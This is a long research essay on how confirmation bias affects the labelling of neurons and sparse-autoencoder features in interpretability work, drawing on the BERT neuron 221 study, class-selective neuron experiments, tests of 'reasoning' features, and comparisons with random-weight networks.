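Gerber and Green argue that rating evidence as less convincing when it contradicts one's beliefs doesn't prove bias. They imagine a supervisor who has heard from a dozen co-workers that an employee is doing a poor job. Another co-worker then says the employee is very capable. The supervisor has no prior reason to consider this report less reliable than the others, but it is still probably wrong.

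Their formula for a Bayesian reader is

new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) · σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Here the variance σ₀² measures the reader's uncertainty about the old estimate, and the variance σ₁² measures the uncertainty of the report. If the first twelve reports average 3 out of 10 and all reports are equally reliable, the thirteenth gets a weight of 1/13, so a score of 8 from the last co-worker raises the estimate to only about 3.4.

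The supervisor can call the last report unconvincing and still reason correctly, as long as their estimate moves towards it. Ignoring the report would be bias. So would shrinking bad news by some fraction while taking good news in full, which is how Gerber and Green model selective perception.

A subtler mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 5% probability, and an experiment then supports it with a likelihood ratio of 16. The probability should rise to 46%, so the analyst can reasonably remain unconvinced. But if the analyst decides that the experiment must be poor because its conclusion is implausible, and cuts the ratio to 4, the probability rises to only 17%. This is a mistake because the analyst already accounted for the implausibility when choosing the 5%.

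Researchers can also use plausibility to decide how hard to look for mistakes. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that plausibility should play an important role in evaluating research, and Edwards and Smith point out that searching an argument for a flaw takes effort, which is best spent where a flaw is likely. Each such decision may be sensible, but a whole field that follows this policy will keep many of the errors in its expected results while finding those in its unexpected results.

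### The same habits in interpretability research

An analyst who labels a feature only from its top-activating examples is in much the same position as most of Wason's students. Every example activates the feature strongly, so the analyst doesn't see weaker activations that don't fit the label, or inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Such labels were wrong for neuron 221 of the language model BERT and for several supposed "reasoning" features. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues acted like the six students who succeeded when they tested their code error feature on misspelt English and on other programming languages.

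Researchers are also selective about which features they show readers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found many features whose automatic labels did not match how they activated or what they did when forced to a high value. It found no consistent way to tell from a description whether a feature would behave as expected, and suggests that the features in prominent demonstrations may be unrepresentative.

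Pictures and lists of examples can be interpreted in many ways. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) compares inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find their own biases. *DECODE* (2026) reports this among experts who were checking feature labels. One expert, P1, could not interpret the examples for feature 582, so chose "careful examination of records" from a group of machine-written explanations. On rereading the examples, P1 found several mismatches and marked the label for revision. Another expert, P2, read the machine-written explanations before the examples, and they anchored P2's interpretation of several features.

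Researchers can easily skip checking results they welcome, and *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) shows why such checks are worthwhile. The paper studies attempts to trace a language model's social bias to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers expected the length of the model's responses to distort their measurements, as it had in related work, and the correlations overwhelmingly supported this explanation. They still ran an intervention to test it, which ruled out response length as the cause.

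Giving people more evidence may not help if they fit it to their first impression. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw three kinds of explanation of the same model side by side. They often settled on one, then used the others to confirm it or disregarded those that were hard to reconcile with it. One participant mistook a chart of how predictions change with a single input for a ranking of the inputs' importance, then took apparent agreement with a second chart as proof. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's answer before judging a question were biased towards that answer, even under conditions designed to counteract the bias.

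The feeling of having understood is also unreliable. Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network. In one study, the maps did not improve people's predictions of what the network would do, and in the other they helped only slightly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood charts explaining biased models, the less they trusted the charts.

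SAE features did better in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), where they carried enough information to judge whether a model had toxic comments in its training data. But a language model, Qwen3-14B, made the judgement in place of a person, so the test doesn't show whether a human analyst with a favourite theory would use that information well.

### Neurons that respond to one class

The history of class-selective neurons shows how an intuitive finding can lead a field to expect too much. These neurons in image classifiers respond far more to one class of images, such as dogs, than to the rest. Neuroscientists had studied brains neuron by neuron for a century and won several Nobel prizes for it, so it seemed natural to explain artificial networks the same way. Interest grew in 2017, when Radford and colleagues reported a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was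 positive or negative.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, use a common measure of selectivity:

SI = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an SI of 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class has an SI of 1.

If a network relies on such neurons to recognise their classes, removing them should lower its accuracy. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and found that more selective neurons were no more important than others. They also compared networks and found that those with more selective neurons did no better on new images, or did worse. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons, but found that selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed many neurons together. Zhou and colleagues found that removing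 a selective neuron lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the one it responded to, and that gains on other classes could hide the loss. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron and found little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

Removing a neuron to test its importance has two weaknesses. Other neurons may duplicate its function, which makes it look unimportant. Removal also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons, because the network had already been trained with them.

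Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (average SI)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In ResNet18, a standard image network, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting selectivity to 0.12 left accuracy close to its original level. A smaller network, ResNet20, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

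Discouraging selectivity in single neurons might have only moved it to directions that combine several neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the direction with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it barely changed. Their result therefore counts more against reading single neurons than against reading directions, as SAEs do. They also caution that they tested only image classifiers.

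*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that a ResNet-50 depends on its most selective neurons early in training. It also confirmed that once the network is fully trained, removing these neurons does less damage than removing random ones, so those that remain may be left over from early training. The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that strongly affect the choice of "an" suggest that small groups of neurons can have large effects in language models.

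### Would a surprise score offset the bias?

The argument for a surprise score is that analysts overrate results they expect, and ranking those results low cancels out the overrating. Research on class-selective neurons seems to support this. In 2017, finding another neuron that responded to dogs would have scored low because it would have surprised nobody. The discovery that removing such neurons often does little harm to the network would have scored high, so a reader who followed the ranking would have learned about it early.

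The experiments above support the premise about overrating, but they don't show a fixed amount of it that a score could subtract. In *Overinference from Weak Signals, Underinference from Strong Signals* (Thaler, 2021), people drew conclusions that were too strong from weak evidence and too weak from strong evidence, so the right correction would vary from finding to finding.

Ranking findings by surprise also directs an analyst's attention without correcting too strong a belief in expected findings. If an analyst already believes a false but expected label, putting it at the bottom of the list leaves that belief intact and makes the analyst less likely to check it. People already scrutinize unexpected results more severely than expected ones, and putting the unexpected results at the top can make this difference larger.

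The score also ranks only the labels that someone has already proposed. Suppose a feature fires on all kinds of formal letters, but its top examples are complaints, and an analyst looking for emotions calls it "anger". If the analyst gave an anger feature a 70% chance beforehand, the label carries 0.5 bits. "Formal letters", at 5%, would carry 4.3 bits and rank near the top, but nobody has proposed it. The maximum-entropy score avoids this problem because it uses only the activations, but the analyst still has to interpret the top pattern and can read "anger" into it then.

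The background model comes from the same analyst. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, warn that probabilities obtained by interviewing experts can reflect the quirks of both the experts and the interview method. When the score also depends on beliefs after the result, a more biased analyst gives a refutation a lower score, even though that analyst most needs the correction. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a feature makes a model lie, and then sees an experiment that favours the opposite conclusion by 16 to 1. Belief should fall to 20%, a shift of 1.2 bits. An analyst who gives unwelcome evidence half its weight, on a logarithmic scale, treats the ratio as 4 to 1 and stops at 50%, which scores 0.32 bits. At a quarter of the weight, belief falls only to 67% and the score is 0.07 bits. A language model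 could supply the beliefs instead, but *Confirmation bias* cites several studies that found the same bias in language models.

People can also change their expectations after seeing a result. Some of Wason's students, told that their rule was wrong, announced the same rule in new words. One replaced "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones" with a rule about adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second, which is equivalent. An analyst whose deception feature fires on ordinary fiction could similarly rename it "narrative deception" and report a success. The surprise score also depends on how likely the analyst claims to have thought the result was. It is 1 bit if they claim 50% and 4.3 bits if they claim 5%.

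Rewarding surprise gives people a reason to choose the smaller number. It also gives them a reason to pick the most startling label that fits the top examples, which is another form of selective testing. Startling claims also need stronger evidence. If two claims pass a test with a likelihood ratio of 16, one with a prior probability of 50% rises to 94%, while one with a prior probability of 2% rises to only 25%. The surprising results about class-selective neurons likewise needed follow-up, because duplicate neurons could have produced them.

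Some of these problems have partial remedies. Recording forecasts before an experiment, as the Social Science Prediction Platform does, stops people from rewriting their expectations afterward. Leavitt and Morcos also recommend that researchers state in advance what result would count against their hypothesis. They consider "we should find feature-selective neurons" a weak prediction. A strong one would be that removing curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity, and would include the rival prediction that removing directions should do more damage if the network relies on those instead. The analyst then has to write down a second interpretation before seeing the result, but this doesn't help with interpretations nobody has thought of.

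It would be easy to have analysts read a feature's examples before they see any proposed label. They could also compare similar features side by side. In *DECODE*, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and its neighbour fired only on "state". By comparing the two, participant P1 saw that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary split that neither feature's explanation revealed. The experts made little use of the interpretability scores they had, so analysts might also make little use of a surprise score placed beside each label.

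Accountability may help as well. Gerber and Green describe a 1995 study by Schuette and Fazio in which people's attitudes to the death penalty strongly predicted how they rated research on it, except among those who expected their ratings to be compared with an expert panel's. *Confirmation bias* reports persistent bias, which is a reason not to rely on accountability alone.

None of these measures leads analysts to recheck the expected findings at the bottom of the list, but random spot checks would. If a team tested a random 40 of 1,000 low-ranked labels on new inputs and found that ten were wrong, it would estimate that about a quarter of the 1,000 were wrong. It would then need to fix its background model before ranking anything else.

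## Features misread from the examples used to label them

In two well-documented cases, a striking pattern in the inputs that activated a feature suggested a label, but checks on new inputs showed that the label was wrong. Because the patterns were real, these cases are a hard test for any score that rewards improbable patterns.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

For their 2021 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues fed 624,712 sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they kept the last layer's 768 activations at a special token that marks the start, a common way to summarise a whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron, sorted each collection by one neuron at a time, and read the top ten sentences.

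For neuron 221, they describe what they found in three of the collections:

| Collection | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

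The label in the last row is an interpretation of the three sentences printed in the paper, which doesn't name their pattern. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have called this a neuron for song titles, and someone who had seen only the Wikipedia passages would have said historical events.

To find out how common this was, they made three kinds of lists, each with ten sentences. Some lists held the top-ranked sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some held those for a random direction, which mixes all 768 activations with random weights, and the rest held sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences in each list. They knew which collection the list came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

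| List of ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Patterns were also stronger in the top sentences, where they covered nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random lists. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

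The random directions matter most because nothing in BERT's design singles out a random mix of 768 activations, yet the top sentences for these mixes looked just as meaningful as those for neurons. The samples are small, though, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals would be about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. The study therefore shows clearly that top sentences have more in common than random ones, but it can't rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

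### Why the ten sentences resemble one another

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to BERT's geometry, the datasets and the annotators. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so within a dataset, questions about songs form one cluster and questions about programming another. The ten sentences furthest along any direction lie at the edge of the dataset, often in a single cluster, so they tend to resemble one another whichever direction the analyst picks. The four datasets also occupy separate regions of activation space, so the same direction can lead to a cluster of song questions in one dataset and a cluster of dated events in another.

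The evidence for separate clouds is strong, since a simple linear classifier identified with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The evidence for clumps is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a list's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. Both numbers are small, and although the difference is unlikely to be chance over all the data, chance could explain it in two of the four collections.

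The six annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, finding between 0.56 and 1.6 per list on average. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. But removing that 1%, or even the furthest 10%, did not eliminate the effect.

Some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning. To look for them, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each of the four collections into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, but only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four. So about one in seventeen of the trends found in one collection held in the other three.

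### Scoring the song label

A surprise score for someone's first look at the Quora questions would have depended on what the background model predicted for the top ten sentences. One analyst might expect them to be no more alike than ten random sentences. Another might already know that BERT groups similar sentences, and expect the top ten to look like those for a random direction. The annotators' results supply a probability for each.

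Suppose both analysts are initially 20% confident that the neuron has a single meaning, and assume that such a neuron would always produce a pattern.

| Expectation for the top ten | Chance of a pattern | Information content | Belief in a single meaning afterwards | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like random sentences | 14% | 2.9 bits | 64% | 0.67 bits |
| Like a random direction's top ten | 82% | 0.3 bits | 23% | 0.005 bits |

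One analyst learns a lot from the pattern, while the other learns almost nothing. In 2021 the expectation in the top row would have seemed natural, but the comparison with random directions should have led analysts to abandon it.

These figures reflect only whether there was some pattern, and the particular pattern can be far less likely to arise by chance. If 1% of a collection's sentences have some property, the chance that at least seven of ten random sentences have it is about one in a trillion, or 40 bits. The annotators could have noticed many other properties instead, but even a million alternatives would subtract only 20 bits. That leaves about 20 bits, enough to conclude that something in BERT grouped those sentences.

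The Wikipedia passages affect the score differently from the random directions. They show that the song label is wrong, but the pattern in the Quora questions is still real and no less improbable under the same background model. Anyone who repeats the sorting will get the same ten questions, and an analyst using De Bie's framework, which describes only the data at hand, would be right to report them. The mistake is to go from "the top ten Quora questions for this neuron are about songs" to "this neuron responds to songs", because the second claim also covers novels and encyclopedias.

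### Do labels still change with the data?

BERT is an old model, and the study used whole-sentence summaries, whereas researchers now mostly read activations token by token. Some later work avoids part of the problem. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons whose output favours one particular next word, and they argue that such neurons should behave more consistently than BERT's. For each neuron, they examined prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of books, code, academic papers and web pages. But they looked only at the strongest activations, and they accept that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

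Mixing sources doesn't help if the check on the label is unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for about 250 SAE features from each of two language models on the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code. Across four scoring methods, the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features was between 0.03 and 0.15 for the smaller model and between 0.02 and 0.41 for the larger one. With OpenAI's scoring method, the ten best-labelled features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. Specialisation may explain why a feature scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code, but it can't explain this mismatch, because the Pile and C4 are both general web text.

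For three of the four methods, even two random draws of examples from the same collection gave top-ten lists with little or no more overlap than chance. The wording of the labels stayed similar, though. The labels therefore seem steadier than those in the BERT study, but the scores that should tell good labels from bad ones are not. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores are repeatable, so even a stable score could be higher for wrong labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites the BERT case as a reason to confirm labels on several datasets. It also found that a popular scoring method that uses a mixture of top-activating and random examples fails one of the paper's sanity checks.

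A wrong label can be true of every example that suggested it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the label did not activate it. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the examples gave no reason to doubt the label.

### Selecting "reasoning" features by contrast

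Labels can also be wrong when they come from contrasting two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues tested labels that came from contrasting reasoning text with ordinary text from the Pile. They used two collections of reasoning text, one with 1,000 hard mathematics problems and worked solutions, and the other with 6,000 questions on general subjects and written-out reasoning. They cut all texts to 64 tokens before ranking the features by Cohen's d.

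In the main experiments, the top 100 features had a mean d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection. Statisticians consider values in this range medium to large. The contrast is real, but a worked solution differs from a web page in subject, layout and phrasing as well as in containing reasoning. It is full of "wait", "let me" and "first, I need to", and a feature that responded only to those words would also have a large d.

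The lists also depended on the data, much as BERT's labels did. For the same model and layer, the top-100 lists from the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 features, though that is still many more than the one or none expected by chance.

### Why an SAE might prefer the word to the reasoning

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cue words. Suppose that the activations on reasoning text have the form

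h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for the cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The rest, b·g, is reasoning that varies from text to text, with its strength spread evenly and at random over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to one another and to v₁. Suppose also that the SAE already has the right directions and only has to set how active each one is. It minimises the usual SAE training loss, where λ is the weight of the penalty on active features.

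The solution is simple. Each component moves towards zero by λ/2, and a component smaller than λ/2 disappears. The cue loses a little because all its strength is in one component. The varied part can lose nearly everything because each of its components is small. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of its squared strength that survives is at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ·√(k − 1) / (2b)

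If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, every component loses 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared strength. If the reasoning varies over four directions, its components have a typical size of 0.5, and on average 42% of its squared strength survives. If it varies over 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1 and 0.24% survives, which is below the formula's upper limit of 1.4%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar limit for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest components.

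The argument assumes that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own. If a network did have one direction that was active whenever it read or produced reasoning, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem can't show whether real networks have such a direction, which is the point in dispute. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

### Inserting the words without the reasoning

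They first tested each candidate feature by taking the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and adding them to text that contains no reasoning. They inserted a few into passages from the Pile, for example three tokens in a 64-token passage, and compared the feature's activation on 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the one that had the largest effect.

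The abstract reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activated across 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. That range covers only the 14 main combinations, and the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%. The count also includes candidates with effects as weak as a d of 0.2. If activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that an altered passage activates the feature more than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% at a d of 0.8.

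| Models | Features with at least a weak effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Features with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (the 14 main combinations) | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The test is therefore strong evidence against many candidates in the main experiments but much weaker evidence against those in the Gemma 2 models. Inserted words may not account for all of a feature's activation even when they raise it. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation almost to its level on reasoning text, but the median reached less than half that level.

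In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, another group (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) repeated the test on the DeepSeek model and compared it with a measure of how much context a feature depends on. They calculate how strongly the feature's activation responds to a small change at each earlier position in the text, convert these responses to shares of their total, and take the entropy of the shares. A feature that depends on one token scores 0 bits, and one that depends equally on 16 tokens scores 4 bits.

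As expected, features that inserted words could easily activate depend less on context. If we pick one such feature and one that inserted words hardly affect, the second has the higher score 73% to 84% of the time. But the average difference is small. In one layer, for example, the averages are 4.0 and 4.6 bits. Even the features that Ma and colleagues call "token-driven" seem to depend on a good deal of surrounding text, so the label "detects the word *wait*" would often be too narrow.

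### Counterexamples for the remaining features

For candidates that hardly responded to inserted words, Ma and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the feature detects and then write texts to show that it does not detect reasoning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase of a reasoning text counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

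The main experiments tested 248 features with this procedure, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. None of the 117 features from the three additional models qualified either. An appendix on how quickly the procedure finished counts only 153 features instead of 248 and doesn't explain the difference.

Feature 1123 in Gemma-3-4B was highly active on a solution to a math problem in which Jane has seven stickers and gives four away. It was also active on "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply". When Gemini rewrote the sticker solution in plain sentences, without "I" or "first", the activation disappeared. Gemini concluded that the feature detects a first-person style built from words such as "effectively", "thoroughly" and "next".

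The texts that wrongly activated the features are convincing evidence, because a description of filtering water is not reasoning, however it is worded. The paraphrases are less convincing. One for feature 1123 says that healthcare benefits from machine learning and lists some applications. It keeps the original's conclusions but has no visible steps, so a feature that really tracked reasoning might not have activated either.

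Ma and colleagues also don't report a control, such as trying the procedure on features whose labels have passed other tests, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so it might have found counterexamples to some correct labels too. We therefore can't tell how much to conclude from zero out of 248. The model also read the texts rather than writing them while solving a problem. A feature could matter when the model writes its own reasoning without activating on every piece of reasoning it reads.

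Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion in a similar way, because they tested only single features chosen by differences in activation. A feature might respond to both cue words and reasoning, or a network might spread its reasoning over many features or represent it in a form that no single direction captures. They recommend treating a contrast as a hypothesis and leave open whether SAEs can represent reasoning.

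### Steering results and the studies in question

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment, in which they added one of three features, at twice its maximum strength, to the activations of Gemma-3-12B. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Feature added | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
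| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

In their ICML summary, Ma and colleagues say that changing such features has little effect on benchmark performance, which doesn't fairly describe a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. The fall still doesn't show that feature 1053 is involved in reasoning, because a large push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and they didn't try a random direction for comparison.

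As of December 2026, the researchers whose features Ma and colleagues questioned appear not to have published a reply. The original studies offer evidence that Ma and colleagues' tests don't address. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) chose features that respond to words associated with reasoning. Amplifying these features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the models' written reasoning 20.5% longer. The paper also reports that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein raised the log-probability of the answer by copying a small set of features from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run without it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses features that promote words typical of a reasoning strategy. Controlling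 the strategy through these features corrected some wrong answers, for a gain of 7 percentage points.

These results show that the features can be useful, but a cue word could also produce longer answers and higher scores. A feature that makes a model write "wait" may prompt it to check its work using abilities that lie elsewhere in the network.

In a partial test, Lin and colleagues amplified one feature chosen by Galichin and colleagues' method, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by 3.9 percentage points. Amplifying a random fifth of the SAE's features raised it by 3.6 points. The comparison is uneven, since the first intervention changed one feature and the second changed about 13,000. Still, it shows that higher accuracy after steering is weak evidence for the label "reasoning".

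A clearer case comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. An earlier study had selected 25 features by comparing plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak. Amplifying them made the model safer, which suggests that they recognise harmful intent. But that label was wrong for 21 of the 25, which were active almost only at the first position of a plain request, whatever it asked for. Amplifying those 21 raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while a random push of the same size raised it to 63%. Amplifying the four features that did respond to the content made no difference.

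The same ambiguity appears in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which suppressed three prominent features of a model's reasoning mode and found that the model became much worse at producing formal mathematical notation. The paper concludes that the features encode reasoning and formatting together, but the result fits equally well with features that encode mainly formatting.

### Scoring the reasoning label

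Suppose that a feature fires on 400 of 1,000 reasoning texts and 100 of 1,000 ordinary ones. These invented numbers give a d of about 0.7, which is typical of the candidates. If an analyst's background model contains only the feature's overall firing rate, one text in four, then a difference at least this large carries about 190 bits for that analyst, and the finding goes to the top of the list.

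Suppose the analyst also knows that the word that most strongly activates the feature occurs in 400 of the reasoning texts and 100 of the others, and expects the feature to fire where the word appears. The background model then predicts firing rates of 40% and 10%, and the same finding carries about 2 bits.

The word counts were already available, so a careful analyst could have used this second model before anyone ran an experiment. The insertion test then shows which features the model is right for. The remaining candidates are harder to deal with because a surprise score can only discount explanations that someone has thought of and written down. To make feature 1123 unsurprising, for example, the background model would have to include a style of writing that nobody had described until Gemini proposed it.

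As with BERT, some of the later evidence counts against the label but not the pattern. The sentence about the colony's water supply makes it much less likely that feature 1123 tracks reasoning, but the feature is still more active on the original reasoning texts than on the Pile. A ranking should therefore list the pattern and the label as separate entries, where researchers usually write one. The analyst can add "This feature fires more on these solutions than on these web pages" to the background model right after reading it, but should leave out "This feature represents reasoning" until that claim has held up on texts that separate reasoning from the words that usually accompany it.

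## Features that also appear in untrained networks

The comparison with random directions in BERT kept the trained network and changed only the direction. A stricter comparison runs the same method on a null network, which lacks the mechanism in question, usually because its weights are random. An ordinary background model represents what the analyst expects, while a null network shows what the method would produce if the network had learned nothing. If the trained and null networks give the same result, that result is not evidence of learning, however much it surprised the analyst.

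*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

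The paper repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tests whether the activations correlate with the review being positive. Some correlations pass the usual 5% level, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicts whether the review was positive better than chance. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests and calls this the easy case, because the correction would remove the correlations. In the harder cases, the effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

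### Testing probes against random networks

For those cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test. The analyst scores the finding on the real network, then applies the same method to many null networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null networks)

A p-value of p converts to −log₂ p bits of information. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so a finding can score at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. This many networks is enough to dismiss a finding, but the scores are too coarse to rank the findings that pass.

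The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. The first predicts whether a film review is positive from the average of BERT's activations. It does much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but no layer does detectably better than the random networks. The second predicts each word's part of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Random networks do well because they still give every word its own consistent pattern of activations. A probe can learn that the pattern for "the" indicates an article, and presumably that the pattern for "terrible" indicates a bad review.

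The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. Earlier work treated success at this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The null networks keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explains about 38%. The trained layers explain slightly more than the word vectors, and by the last few layers they explain clearly more than the random ones.

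BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the probe's success isn't evidence that it has. The choice of null network also matters, because each kind tests something different. Randomising one block tests whether that block contributes anything, and a partly trained copy of the model can show when a feature appeared. Randomly rotating a layer's activations keeps the distances between them but scrambles the neurons, so it tests whether individual neurons are special.

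A finding can pass the analyst's test of surprise and fail the null network's test, or the reverse:

| | A network with random layers gives the same result | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst expected it | A feature fires on the word "papers" | BERT's middle layers are the best place to read parts of speech |
| The analyst did not expect it | A probe can read a city's coordinates from the activations | Forcing up the internal-conflict feature leads Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal the "forgotten" word |

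A surprise score is higher for both findings in the bottom row. The city coordinates could well score higher than the parts of speech, even though most of the city result also appears when the layers are random. Running the null network is unnecessary for the last cell, because a model with random weights writes gibberish and there is no word to find.

Once analysts know what random networks produce, they can add it to the background model, and the coordinates stop being surprising. Analysts can therefore also use a null network to learn what they should have expected.

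### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects the scores that researchers use for feature labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

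- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token instead of word vectors.

Llama-3.1-70B wrote a label for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE. The model then saw passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

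In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions is wider in the smallest models. The random networks are also closer to the trained one than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues varied the number of features in the SAE and how many could be active at once, but they tested only one family of models.

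Suppose 50% of the features in a trained network have labels that score above 0.8, compared with 40% in a random network. These figures are invented, but the overlap is similar to that in the study. An analyst who is 50% sure that a feature reflects something the network learned should be only 56% sure after seeing a score above 0.8, a change of 0.01 bits.

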